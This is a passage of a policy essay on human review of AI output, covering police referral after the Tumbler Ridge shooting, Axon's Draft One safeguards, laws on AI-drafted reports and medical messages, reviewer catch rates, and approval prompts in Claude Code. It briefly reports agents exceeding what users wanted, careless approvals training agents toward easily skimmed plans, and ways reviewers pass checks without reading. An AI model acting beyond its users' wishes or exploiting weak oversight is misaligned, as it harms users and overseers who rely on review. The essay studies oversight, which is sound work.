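The software flagged the conversations, and people reviewed them. If anything failed, it was the decision about what to do next. A rule that only required a person to review flagged conversations would have changed nothing, because OpenAI already did that. The rule would also have needed to set a threshold for telling the police, or at least specify who decides.

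Many people write violent fiction or fantasies and never hurt anyone, and outsiders cannot tell how unusual this account looked at the time without knowing how many similar accounts OpenAI reviewed that month. A lower threshold would send the police more reports about harmless people. But OpenAI has since lowered its threshold. After a meeting in Ottawa that ministers called "disappointing", it told the Canadian government that it would refer the June 2025 account to the police if it discovered it today, according to *Tumbler Ridge shooter had second ChatGPT account, OpenAI reveals*.

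On 10 June, the Canadian government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act. DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada’s Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026) lists crisis intervention requirements for chatbots and a ban on chatbots posing as humans among the bill's provisions. The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026) reports that the crisis protocols would cover self-harm, suicide and violence. In that report, Wyatt Tessari L’Allié, founder of AI Governance and Safety Canada, welcomed the bill but said its effectiveness would depend on the details. The most important detail for a case like Tumbler Ridge is when a company must call the police, because a protocol that only shows the user a hotline number would not protect anyone else.

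British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said the bill fell short of what the province had asked for (The Canadian Press, *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says*, 2026). In July the province was planning legal action against OpenAI for not notifying the police (Strickland, *B.C. Government Considering Legal Action Against OpenAI Following Tumbler Ridge Shooting*, 2026). In September Sharma asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to ensure accountability for AI (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*, 2026).

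Around the same time, media reports suggested that ChatGPT had coached the shooter. If so, the chatbot's own answers were part of the problem, and a reviewer's decision about a referral would not fully fix that. Prime Minister Mark Carney promised that Parliament would address AI safety in the autumn, but it was unclear whether this meant Bill C-34 or a separate law (Karadeglija, 2026, *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*).

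Bill C-34 had not become law by 5 December. Marc Miller, the minister responsible, had defended it to a House of Commons committee the week before. The bill is likely to be amended, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026).

### Privacy and hidden distress

Some users talk to a chatbot because no person is involved. Techdirt's *We Need A More Serious Discussion About Suicide And AI Chatbots* quotes an anonymous ChatGPT user who credits it with saving their life because they could talk openly about being suicidal and "not have someone call the police". Human takeover, family alerts and police referrals all put that openness at risk, as does having employees read conversations.

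Users who expect such a response may also hide their distress. Transformer's *Less liability could solve the AI chatbot suicide problem* notes that nearly half of Americans with a known mental health condition never seek help, and that fear of intervention without consent is one reason. People are often more candid with computers than with other people, but if the student knows that one sentence could wake her parents, she may leave it out. The software then can't flag her distress, and she loses a place to talk about it.

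An article in the Columbia Political Review's *You’re Absolutely Right* supports passing flagged conversations to people who can decide whether to intervene. It points out that the law already requires therapists and teachers to report signs of suicide or intended violence, which shows that society accepts some breaches of confidence to save lives. The comparison is less persuasive as a model for chatbots, because a therapist knows the patient and can explain the limits of confidentiality at the start, while a reviewer at a chatbot company has a few lines of text from a stranger.

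Companies also have a chance to help when users are candid with a chatbot. Techdirt suggests that people who open up this way could get help earlier, and that some clinicians encourage patients to discuss their chatbot conversations with them. This depends on users continuing to open up, which is a good reason to start by offering help that the student can refuse.

The student's wish for privacy matters a great deal when the main risk is to herself, but a potential school shooter's matters much less because other people's lives are at risk. A sensible rule would let a company alert the police without the user's consent when a trained reviewer finds a serious threat to others. For suicide, it would allow contact without consent only when the danger is immediate, and would require the company to tell users this before they start.

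How many users would stop mentioning suicide is unknown. China's rules offer a chance to find out, since companies there could compare how often users mentioned it before and after 15 July. A drop in mentions would be hard to interpret, because it could mean that fewer users were in distress or that more were hiding it. Anonymous surveys of the same users could help distinguish these explanations.

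## Sign-off on AI-drafted police reports and medical messages

A police officer or doctor who uses an AI drafting tool is already there to approve the draft, so no outside reviewer is needed. The law can then require sign-off, a recorded act by which a named person accepts responsibility for an AI-drafted document.

Suppose a shop owner accuses a man of walking out with a jacket. An officer repeats the accusation to the man, who says "yeah" to show that he is listening. The AI-drafted police report says that he admitted taking the jacket, and the officer signs it.

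### How Draft One turns audio into a report

Axon makes Draft One and also sells Tasers and many of the body cameras that US police wear. Its *Draft One User Guide* (2026) describes how an officer uses the product.

1. The officer stops recording. The audio uploads automatically, software transcribes it, and five minutes later the officer can ask for a draft.
2. The officer selects one or more recordings and enters the type of incident, the severity of any charge and whether there was an arrest.
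3. Draft One suggests details that the transcript may lack. The officer can type or dictate them, or skip this step.
4. Draft One writes between about 200 and 800 words, by default in the first person, as if the officer were speaking. The officer inserts the draft into the report or discards it.
5. The officer revises the text, types their name under a statement, and either copies the text into the department's own records system or submits the report to a supervisor.

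Axon's software works from what people said and doesn't analyse the video. If someone shakes their head while saying "yeah", the draft cannot reflect that unless the officer mentions it aloud. Axon therefore advises officers to describe aloud what they see, and warns them not to assume that a draft is complete or accurate.

The transcript appears next to the draft, and an officer with the right permission can play the recording. But when a department creates a new category of user, Axon's default setting lets those users read transcripts and generate drafts but not play the recordings. Unless the department changes this setting, an officer in that category may have to check the draft against the same transcript the AI used, even if that transcript contains errors.

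### The checks inside the software

Draft One has several features meant to make officers read the draft. The table lists what each one requires and how an officer could satisfy it without reading closely.

| Check | What the officer must do | Can the department switch it off? | How to pass without close reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blanks marked "[INSERT]" | Deal with every blank before submitting | The guide lists no such setting | Delete the blanks |
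| Deliberate obvious errors | Remove them before copying or submitting | Yes, it is optional | Skim for absurd sentences |
| Minimum change | Alter 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of the words | Yes, or make it only a recommendation | Delete words or move them around |
| Blocked incident types | Write the report without Draft One | Yes, though felonies and arrests are blocked by default | Enter a different incident type, which the log will show |
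| Signed statement | Type their name | No, but it can change the wording | Type their name |

The deliberate errors are very obvious. One of Axon's examples involves a spy network of highly trained squirrels. An officer who removes the squirrels has at least looked at the draft, but could still miss a false confession written in the usual style of a police report. The software also won't release the text until all the planted errors are gone, so every officer eventually passes, and passing doesn't measure how many real errors the officer would catch.

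The minimum-change rule can make a report worse. If a 500-word draft is accurate, a 40% threshold forces the officer to change 200 correct words. The rule measures only the amount of editing, so rearranging a paragraph counts as much as correcting the false confession.

The signature step also has a gap, because an officer can copy up to half of the draft before having to sign, in pieces of up to 250 characters. This may be convenient for someone who wants one sentence, but the false confession could easily fit in one piece.

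Some police departments disable the optional checks, and many don't disclose that AI wrote their reports, according to a Mother Jones investigation by Tekendra Parmar discussed in Marketplace's *Police depts. are quietly disabling AI report safeguards* (2025). Checks that are switched on can also fail. Axon told police in Frederick, Colorado, that a bug had let officers get around the safeguards at least three times, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group.

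### What California and Utah require

California's SB 524, passed in 2025, makes some of these steps a legal duty. The California Legislature's *Penal Code section 13663* requires every law enforcement agency to have a policy for official reports written wholly or partly with AI. Under that policy, each report must name every AI program used, state prominently that AI wrote all or part of it, and carry the signature of the person who prepared it. The signature verifies that this person reviewed the contents and that the facts are true and correct.

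The agency must also keep the first draft and an audit trail for as long as it keeps the official report. The law defines the first draft as the initial text "produced solely by artificial intelligence". The audit trail must identify who used the AI and which recordings it worked from.

Axon's default statement does not quite match the California law. In it, the officer acknowledges using Draft One, reviewing the report in detail and believing that it accurately represents their recollection. That belief is a weaker assurance than verifying that the report's facts are true, so a California department needs to rewrite the statement or obtain the required signature elsewhere in the report. It also needs to add the law's exact disclosure sentence, which the Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department's *Law Enforcement use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* tells staff to put on every page.

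The Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which took effect in May 2025, is simpler. It requires a disclaimer and a certification that the author has read the report and reviewed it for accuracy. It does not require the agency to keep the first draft or an audit trail.

Utah's law is broader than California's in one respect. It covers any police record made with generative AI, while California's definition refers to systems that draft narratives from camera recordings or an officer's dictated report. If an officer typed notes into a general chatbot and asked for a report, the officer would clearly need to certify it in Utah, but California's law might not apply.

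As introduced, the Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026) would have gone further by making agencies publish which safeguards their AI products offered, and whether officers had to use each one or could turn it off. A defence lawyer could then have found out in minutes whether the officer in the jacket case had to do more than sign. The bill's examples of safeguards, which included minimum editing, inserted errors and limits on types of crime, closely match Draft One's settings. The summary of a later version mentions publishing the agency's AI policy but no longer mentions settings. The Senate passed the bill 28-0, but it died in the House on 6 March, according to FastDemocracy.

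### The argument over keeping first drafts

While California was still debating SB 524, Draft One didn't save its drafts. An EFF investigation published in July 2025, based on police records and Axon's manuals, found that it was often impossible to tell which parts of a report the AI had written, because the draft disappeared once the officer copied the text and closed the window. Nobody could later check whether officers were correcting errors or approving whatever they were given.

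Some departments could not find their AI-drafted reports. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF they had no way to list them. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, found more than 3,000 from about four months, but only because it required a disclosure in each report and could search for the words "Draft One".

In a recorded discussion that EFF quotes, an Axon product manager said the company did not store the original draft because it did not want to create "more disclosure headaches" for its customers and prosecutors.

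*Cops’ favorite AI tool automatically deletes evidence of when AI was used* (Belanger, 2025) includes a statement from Axon defending the design. Axon argued that Draft One follows the long-standing police practice of saving only the final, approved report. Officers remain fully responsible for the content, and an unalterable log records each use of the tool. Axon had also recently added reports showing how many drafts each officer generated and submitted, which partly addresses EFF's complaint.

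The comparison with ordinary drafts is weak. When an officer revises their own draft, both versions come from someone who was there. Draft One's text comes from a system that only had a transcript, and the officer's job is to correct it. As EFF argues, the AI draft and the officer's final version are two separate records, and discarding the first destroys the evidence of whether the officer corrected it.

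The concern about disclosure is more reasonable. A defence lawyer could take an error that the officer had properly corrected and present it as the officer's own earlier, contradictory account. California's law addresses this by specifying that a draft is not an officer's statement. It requires agencies to keep the draft but sets no separate rule on who may see it, so courts will have to apply their usual evidence rules.

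The prosecutor's office in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, told police that it would not accept any report narrative produced with AI assistance.

EFF predicted that SB 524 would make Draft One, as it then worked, unlawful in California. It later wrote that departments would need Axon to change the product unless they kept copies of the drafts themselves or stopped using it. Axon did change the product. The *Draft One User Guide* (May 2025) describes no way to keep the draft, but the 2026 guide describes a storage option scheduled for release in December 2025.

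The option is off by default, so a California department has to switch it on. A second setting deletes each draft when the department deletes the recordings it was based on. If the department keeps reports longer than recordings, this setting would destroy drafts that the law requires it to keep, and Axon advises such departments not to use it. Redacting a narrative under a partial sealing order can also delete drafts, unless somebody downloads them first.

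### What a signature proves

The signature makes it clear who is responsible for the report. If the man in the jacket case goes to trial and the recording shows that he did not confess, the officer cannot blame the software for what the report says. Knowing this, many officers will probably read the draft more carefully.

A signature doesn't show whether the officer compared every line with the recording or signed at once. The log can sometimes show that an officer signed too quickly to have read the draft. At 250 words a minute, an 800-word draft takes more than three minutes to read, so an officer who signed 20 seconds after it appeared can't have read it all. A gap of half an hour doesn't prove that the officer read it, because they may have been doing something else.

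A stored first draft helps establish how the false confession got into the report. EFF warns that an officer caught in a contradiction could say "the AI wrote that", and that this would be hard to disprove without the draft. The signature makes the officer responsible either way, but it still matters whether the officer carelessly missed the AI's mistake or added a lie. If the first draft contains only the man's reply of "yeah", the officer added the confession while editing.

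If the confession is already in the first draft, its source is less certain. The AI may have misunderstood the "yeah", or the officer may have typed "he admitted it" into the box for additional details before the AI wrote the draft. Draft One does not store what officers type or dictate there and records only that they supplied something. California's law does not clearly require agencies to keep these notes either. Without them, an officer can put a false statement into the AI's draft and later blame the AI for it, so the law should require agencies to keep the notes as well as the draft.

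Keeping first drafts also lets an auditor measure how often officers catch errors. Suppose an auditor compares 100 first drafts with their recordings and finds 40 errors, 30 of which are still in the signed reports. The officers caught the other 10, or 25%. If the department had kept only the signed reports, the auditor could have found the 30 remaining errors but not how many others the officers had corrected.

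Counting edits cannot replace this comparison, because an accurate draft may need no edits and heavy editing may still leave the false confession in place.

### Messages from doctors to patients

Doctors use similar tools to answer patients' messages in online portals. For example, a patient who takes the blood thinner warfarin might ask whether they can take ibuprofen for a sore knee. The AI might draft a reply saying yes, even though the combination increases the risk of serious bleeding.

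California's AB 3030, a 2024 law, applies to clinics, doctors' offices and other health facilities that use generative AI to write or speak to patients about clinical information. Each message must include a disclaimer that AI generated it, along with clear instructions for contacting a person, according to the text quoted by Future of Privacy Forum (2024). The law does not cover messages about appointments and bills, according to ArentFox Schiff's *California Requires Disclaimers for Health Care Providers’ AI-Generated Patient Communications*.

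A clinic can omit the disclaimer and the instructions if a licensed or certified health care provider has "read and reviewed" the message. As with the EU's exception for published text, the clinic can choose between review and a label, so it could lawfully send the ibuprofen reply unread if it included the disclaimer and instructions.

The exemption does not specify what the doctor must check. For the ibuprofen reply, the doctor would need to look at the patient's list of medicines as well as the message. Sometimes the doctor must also work out who is asking. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a test with messages from the accounts of patients aged 12 to 17. GPT-4 detected when a parent or other proxy was writing 76% of the time. It disclosed confidential information without being asked in fewer than 1% of cases, but a doctor who checked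 only the medical facts could miss such a disclosure.

The Medical Board of California (2024) told its members that a doctor who breaks the law comes under the jurisdiction of the state's medical boards. Clinics risk fines and action against their licences. To enforce the exemption, a board would have to establish whether the doctor read a particular message, but the exemption does not require any record of that.

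The software can make the record misleading by adding a false statement of review. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* (2024) reproduces a draft about a patient's knee and elbow pain. The AI-generated text ended with a statement that a named person had "reviewed and edited" the message, although the doctor had not yet reviewed it. The doctor replaced the 103-word draft with a 59-word reply, but a doctor who sent such a draft unchanged would also send a false claim to have edited it.

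### How doctors handled drafts with planted errors

*Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (Biro et al., 2025) tested whether doctors notice mistakes in AI-drafted replies to patients. Twenty practising primary-care doctors answered patient messages in a simulated inbox using AI drafts, four of which contained planted errors. The doctors missed about two thirds of the errors and sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited.

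Under AB 3030, a clinic could claim the exemption for many of those messages, because a licensed doctor had opened each draft and decided to send it, and an outsider could not easily show that the doctor had not read it. The patients would then have received wrong information with no disclaimer.

The experiment was small, and doctors may take more care with real patients. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in real-world pilots used few of the AI drafts and nearly always needed to edit them before sending. This suggests that doctors send fewer drafts unedited in practice than in the experiment. But many edits may concern only tone or length, and a doctor could make such edits to the ibuprofen reply without removing the dangerous advice.

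The review also found inconsistent evidence that the drafts save time, although many clinicians felt less burdened. Careful checking may partly explain the inconsistency. If a doctor has to open the patient's record to verify a draft, writing a two-sentence reply from scratch may take little longer.

### Illinois requires approval in therapy

Illinois took a stricter approach to therapy in August 2025 with its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act. Licensed professionals must review and approve any treatment plans or therapeutic recommendations that AI generates, and a disclaimer does not replace this review. The law also bars them from letting AI make therapeutic decisions on its own or communicate therapeutically with clients, so a therapist could not have a chatbot run a session and sign the notes afterwards.

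Professionals can still use AI to help with administrative work, such as scheduling and billing, and with records, but they remain responsible for that work. If the AI works from a recorded or transcribed session, the client must first consent in writing. The state's professional regulator can impose fines of up to $10,000 per violation.

This removes the choice AB 3030 gives clinics between reviewing and labelling. The review is no easier to verify, because a therapist's approval, like an officer's signature, does not show that anyone read the plan.

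### The four laws compared

| Question | California, police reports | Utah, police reports | California, patient messages | Illinois, therapy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers the step? | Use of covered AI for any part of an official report | Use of generative AI for any part of a police record | The clinic's wish to leave out the disclaimer | An AI-generated treatment plan or recommendation |
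| Who reviews? | The person who prepared the report | The author | A licensed or certified provider | The licensed professional |
| What must they check? | The contents, and that the facts are true | Accuracy | Not specified | Not specified |
| What power do they have? | To withhold their signature | To withhold their certification | Not specified | To approve or refuse |
| What record remains? | Signature, first draft and audit trail | Certification | None required by the exemption | No set record of the review |
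| Who verifies it? | Nobody named | The agency's head can discipline staff who break its policy | Medical boards and licensing authorities | The state's professional regulator |

Illinois has the strictest review requirement, but California's police law provides the best evidence of whether review worked. The California law's main weakness is that it doesn't assign anyone to examine that evidence, so a department could store every first draft without ever comparing one with the recording.

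California could extend the same record-keeping to patient messages fairly easily. The message studies already compare AI drafts with the replies clinicians send, often by measuring how much of the text changed. If clinics had to keep both versions, a medical board could have a doctor check a sample of drafts against the patients' records, then count how many errors like the ibuprofen advice had reached patients.

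## How many errors human reviewers catch

Comparing AI drafts with the versions that people approve gives the catch rate, the share of the AI's errors that reviewers find and correct. The number of errors that reach the public also depends on how often the AI is wrong and how many drafts anyone reads:

errors that get through = N × e × (1 − r × c)

N is the number of outputs, e is the share that contain an error, r is the share that a person reads, and c is the share of errors in those read outputs that the person catches.

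Suppose a press office uses AI to draft 1,000 public notices a year, and 5% of the drafts contain one error each, such as a wrong deadline, for a total of 50 errors. Staff read 80% of the drafts. The drafts they read contain 40 of the errors, and they correct 60% of those, or 24. They miss the other 16, and 10 more are in drafts nobody read. So 26 of the 50 errors get through, even though staff read most of the drafts and catch most of the errors in them.

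| Situation | N | e | r | c | Errors in drafts | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 | 5% | 80% | 60% | 50 | 26 |
| Staff read everything | 1,000 | 5% | 100% | 60% | 50 | 20 |
| Staff catch more | 1,000 | 5% | 80% | 80% | 50 | 18 |
| Better model, equally watchful staff | 1,000 | 4% | 80% | 60% | 40 | 21 |
| Better model, less watchful staff | 1,000 | 4% | 80% | 40% | 40 | 27 |
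| Twice as many drafts, same number read | 2,000 | 5% | 40% | 60% | 100 | 76 |

The formula assumes that each faulty draft contains one error and that errors are as common in unread drafts as in the ones staff read. An office that selects the riskiest drafts to read will do better than the formula predicts. The formula also leaves out mistakes that reviewers add, and gives a misspelled name the same weight as a wrong deadline.

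A model's accuracy is a poor guide to how much human review its work needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two AI systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability, one system needed human review of 39.2% of its work and the other needed 29.6%, probably because the second system's errors were easier to single out for review.

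### How a better model can lower the catch rate

In the fifth row of the table, the model makes fewer errors than at the starting point, but more errors reach the public. This happens if staff catch less than about 44% of the errors. It can't happen if the model improves enough. If the model made only 25 errors, for example, fewer would reach the public than at the starting point even if staff caught none.

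There is good evidence that people are more likely to miss things they rarely see, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found this effect among people who label data for AI systems. In one version of the experiment, they missed more than half of the targets when targets made up 10% of the items. Labelling is simpler than checking a notice, but a press officer who has read 30 correct drafts in a row probably looks less carefully at the next one.

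Reviewers may also lose the skill they need. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, so the operator is least prepared when something goes wrong. She called this an "irony of automation", and Mitchell and colleagues apply it to AI agents. A new press officer who has only ever approved AI drafts may never learn which details in a benefits notice tend to be wrong.

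### Catch rates in experiments

The 60% in the worked example is high. Doctors answering patients' messages in a simulated inbox caught only about a third of the errors planted in their AI drafts. At that rate, the press office would let through about 37 of its 50 errors.

People also miss errors when no AI is involved. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) cites an experiment at a large machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw inserted in a paper. Some of the low catch rates with AI drafts may therefore reflect how hard checking is rather than too much trust in machines.

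*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports an experiment on how people oversee AI agents, programs that carry out a task in many steps, such as editing files and running commands. Some tasks contained silent defects, which gave no visible sign of failure. Participants who missed them often remained highly confident, and seeing the results of the previous round did not correct this.

A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects in tasks that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The samples are too small for either rate to be reliable.

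### The Joint Research Centre's experiment

A reviewer must also be able to tell when the AI is wrong, not just be willing to overrule it. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, studied both in an experiment with 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports the results.

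The researchers first had 528 members of the public add up numbers against the clock and play a game in which they could repay a loan or keep the money. They used the results to train AI models that predicted which people would make good employees or borrowers. The "generic" models used gender and nationality, and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" models left out both.

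Each professional then made 12 choices between two applicants. A generic AI advised 477 participants, a fair one advised 474, and 460 had no advice. Recruiters earned more if their chosen applicant had done more sums, and bankers earned more if theirs had repaid more. The researchers told participants whether relying on their AI could lead them to discriminate, and showed them how each characteristic affected the AI's grades.

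Participants were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one, which discriminated. Without AI, they favoured women and Germans. With the fair AI, the preference for women disappeared but the nationality bias remained. With the generic AI, they discriminated against women and Italians, even though they had been warned and could ignore its advice.

Even when the AI graded one applicant well above the other, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the problem as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow a machine, rather than automation bias, which is trusting it blindly. An employer who saw staff reject so much of the advice might conclude that oversight was working, but the participants' rejections did not remove the discrimination.

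In follow-up interviews, 13 of the professionals said they put their company's interests before their own view of fairness when making decisions, and that they wanted clearer guidance on when to override an AI. In the Commission's summary, the EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

The experiment tested many people who do this kind of work, but the choices were artificial. Recruiters normally see more than six characteristics, and they don't hire people for adding up numbers. The AI also made predictions rather than writing text, so the results are weak evidence of how often a press officer would notice a wrong date.

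People followed AI advice more closely in a University of Washington experiment, according to HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*. Participants picked three of five candidates to interview, first without AI and then with simulated advice that was neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. The four qualified candidates had equal credentials, so even a slight influence from the advice could decide who got an interview.

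### Green's argument against oversight rules

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021, last revised 2022), Ben Green of the University of Michigan examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. Green argues that the policies rely on an ability people mostly lack, because the evidence suggests that people cannot reliably judge an algorithm's advice or correct its mistakes. Green also argues that the policies do harm by making flawed algorithms look safe enough to use.

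The formula shows how this could happen. Suppose the press office's staff would make 20 errors in 1,000 notices if they wrote them by hand. The AI makes 50, which would normally rule it out, but managers adopt it because a person will check the drafts. With the figures in the worked example, 26 errors reach the public, six more than if managers had rejected the tool.

Green argues that the rules also shift the blame. When a wrong deadline gets through, the agency and the company that sold the tool can blame the press officer who approved it, even though that person chose neither the tool nor the workload. Axon defends its police-report software by saying that officers remain fully responsible for the content, a defence that is open to the same objection. Time pressure makes the problem worse. Hindi (2025), in *Green*, quotes Green as saying that overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with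 many cases to review.

Green would make institutions responsible instead. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public would have a chance to review and approve the plan before the agency adopted the algorithm.

### The replies to Green

People do sometimes catch the errors. An opinion article in The Parliament Magazine cites British child welfare experts who corrected an algorithm's bad advice, and the millions of users who have spotted false statements by chatbots. It acknowledges that oversight often fails and calls for the EU to require tests of it. Walter (2023) takes a similar position in a policy brief and recommends using human monitors only where evidence shows that they prevent harm in that specific case.

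This position is closer to Green's than it seems, since Green also wants evidence before an agency relies on a reviewer. They disagree about how often reviewers would pass the test. Green's evidence mostly predates generative AI, but the newer experiments give little reason for more optimism. They do suggest that reviewers' performance varies a great deal with the task, so it is too broad to conclude that people can't oversee AI.

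Johann Laux, a researcher at the University of Oxford, agrees with Green that the answer lies in how institutions organise oversight, and proposes designing it around distrust of the overseers. Democracies have elections, courts and a separation of powers in case officials are incompetent or dishonest, and these safeguards make it reasonable to trust the system. Laux would treat AI overseers the same way, because they may lack the necessary skills or have reasons to overlook problems.

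Laux's six principles would work roughly as follows for the press office:

- Justification: the department shows with evidence that its reviewers can do the job.
- Periodical mandates: it changes its outside auditor from time to time, so that no auditor approves bad work to keep the contract.
- Collective decisions: several people judge the important cases.
- Limited powers: no single overseer controls the whole process, and overseers can check one another.
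- Accountability: people who suffer from an error can challenge it before a regulator or court.
- Transparency: outsiders can see how the oversight works.

Laux acknowledges that these principles can conflict. For example, an auditor who is replaced every two years has less time to learn how the system fails.

Laux suggests adding a third person to the two whom the AI Act requires to verify a biometric match, because two are too few to pool their judgement. This proposal needs care when errors are rare. In the experiment on data labelling, pooling judgements usually helped, but it made results worse when each person was likely to miss the target. If three people each miss 60% of false matches independently, a majority vote misses about 65%. If two such people must both confirm a match, as the Act requires, they miss only 36%, because a false match gets through only when both miss it. The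 voting rule therefore matters more than the number of people, although a rule that lets one person block a match will also block more correct ones.

### Approval prompts in AI agents

An AI agent may ask its user for permission dozens of times a day, before each command it runs or file it changes. Mitchell and colleagues warn of "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying attention to what they approve. Oversight is then weaker than it looks, even though nothing happens until a person agrees. Mitchell and colleagues add that if the developer uses these approvals to train the agent, careless ones can teach it to produce plans that are easy to skim rather than correct.

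Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of Claude Code, its agent for programmers, accepted 93% of approval prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a rate of 97%. These rates do not prove carelessness, because most commands are harmless. If 1% of commands were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%. However, a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips the prompts, which lowers r in the formula even if reviewers stay attentive.

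To measure the catch rate directly, Anthropic had an outside firm recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Once in each session, the text of a permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Auto mode, in which software instead of the user checks each action, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers caught only six that it missed, so requiring approval from both the software and the tester would have stopped 943 commands.

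Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result, since auto mode lets its agent work longer without interruption. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose from a bad command. People protecting their own files may well do better than 13.6%, but would have to do several times better to match the software.

In the company's data from real use, 6.3% of the manual-approval sessions that its safety systems had flagged contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of the flagged auto-mode sessions. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

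An earlier version of the software missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic wrote at the time that auto mode was no substitute for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure, and it still recommends that users review actions on such infrastructure themselves. That is sensible advice for people who will read carefully, but most of the testers did not read carefully.

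Users pay more attention to plans than to single commands. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, though some of these rejections may be about taste rather than safety. Plans come up less often than commands, and users can judge each one as a whole.

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. The developers set limits before an AI agent started, planned the work with it, watched it run and reviewed the result. Much of this oversight happens before there is any output to check, and laws that only require review of the output don't cover it.

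The developers also took shortcuts, such as treating code as correct because it had passed its tests. Mitchell and colleagues, citing the same study, note that the developers also assumed an agent would do what its plan described. Such shortcuts save time, but they miss errors that the tests don't cover or the plan doesn't mention. The sample is too small and too concentrated in one company to show how common these shortcuts are.

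### What Singapore asks for

Singapore has the most detailed official guidance on this problem. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority, accepts that people cannot continuously oversee everything that agents do. It asks organisations to define checkpoints where a person must approve an action:

- High-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data or making a final decision in healthcare.
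- Actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting data, making a payment or sending a message.
- Unusual behaviour, such as an agent opening a database outside its normal work.
- Limits that users set themselves, such as approval for purchases above a certain amount.

Approval requests should be short and make the risk clear, without long logs. Users should be able to edit a complex plan as well as accept or reject it. For high-risk actions, organisations can require a written reason for approval or rejection. If the agent cannot reach a supervisor, it should not act.

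IMDA gives the example of CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese company Tencent. It can read files without permission, but must ask before it changes them or runs commands. It explains complex commands in plain language, including any side effects. If the explanation is accurate, a user who can't read the code for a database backup can still learn that the command will leave the original unchanged.

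Organisations should also audit their reviewers. The framework suggests tracking how often people reject or modify the agent's actions and how quickly they respond, because few rejections and fast responses may mean they are approving actions automatically. These figures are easy to collect, but they don't show how many errors the reviewers missed. Few rejections may also mean that the agent performs well, and the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment often rejected advice without preventing discrimination.

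### Which product features help

Guidelines recommend individual features more confidently than the evidence supports. Several studies also measure over-reliance, meaning how often people accept bad advice, rather than the share of errors reviewers catch in real work.

| Feature | What the evidence shows | Cost in time |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer prompts | Promising: testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and 5% after 50 prompts | Saves time, but something else must check the remaining actions |
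| Users give their own judgement or reasons first | Early evidence of less over-reliance | Thinking and typing at every step, and users may dislike it |
| AI expresses uncertainty in its wording | Less over-reliance in one study | A few seconds of reading |
| Explanations of the AI's advice | Mixed: some kinds helped, but others did not teach people to reject bad advice | Reading time, which can be long |
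| Warnings about bias | Did not prevent discrimination in the Joint Research Centre's experiment | Very little |
| Forced delays | Unproven: people who found defects tended to take longer, but this doesn't show that waiting helps | The length of the delay, every time |

Anthropic did not randomly give some testers fewer prompts, so tiredness from long sessions may partly explain the fall from 17% to 5%. An employer could respond to either cause in a similar way, because fewer prompts and shorter sessions would both leave reviewers fresher.

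In one earlier experiment that Dhanorkar and colleagues cite, phrases expressing uncertainty made people rely less on wrong answers. In another, explanations of what would have changed the AI's answer improved decisions. But people can misread explanations, and in the experiment in The Parliament Magazine, participants showed no learning even when they received an explanation and used the algorithm for several rounds. Expressed uncertainty is also useful only if the AI is less certain when it is wrong. If it confidently put a wrong deadline in a notice, the reviewer would get no warning.

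Awareness of automation bias is the weakest remedy, although the EU's AI Act specifically calls for it. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act focuses on developers and does not adequately address product design and working conditions as causes of the bias. A recruiter who has to finish 200 applications by the end of the day may skim them despite knowing about automation bias.

If writing a reason takes 30 seconds, requiring one for each of 100 prompts a day takes 50 minutes, and users would probably start pasting in the same sentence. Requiring reasons only for the five riskiest actions would take two and a half minutes.

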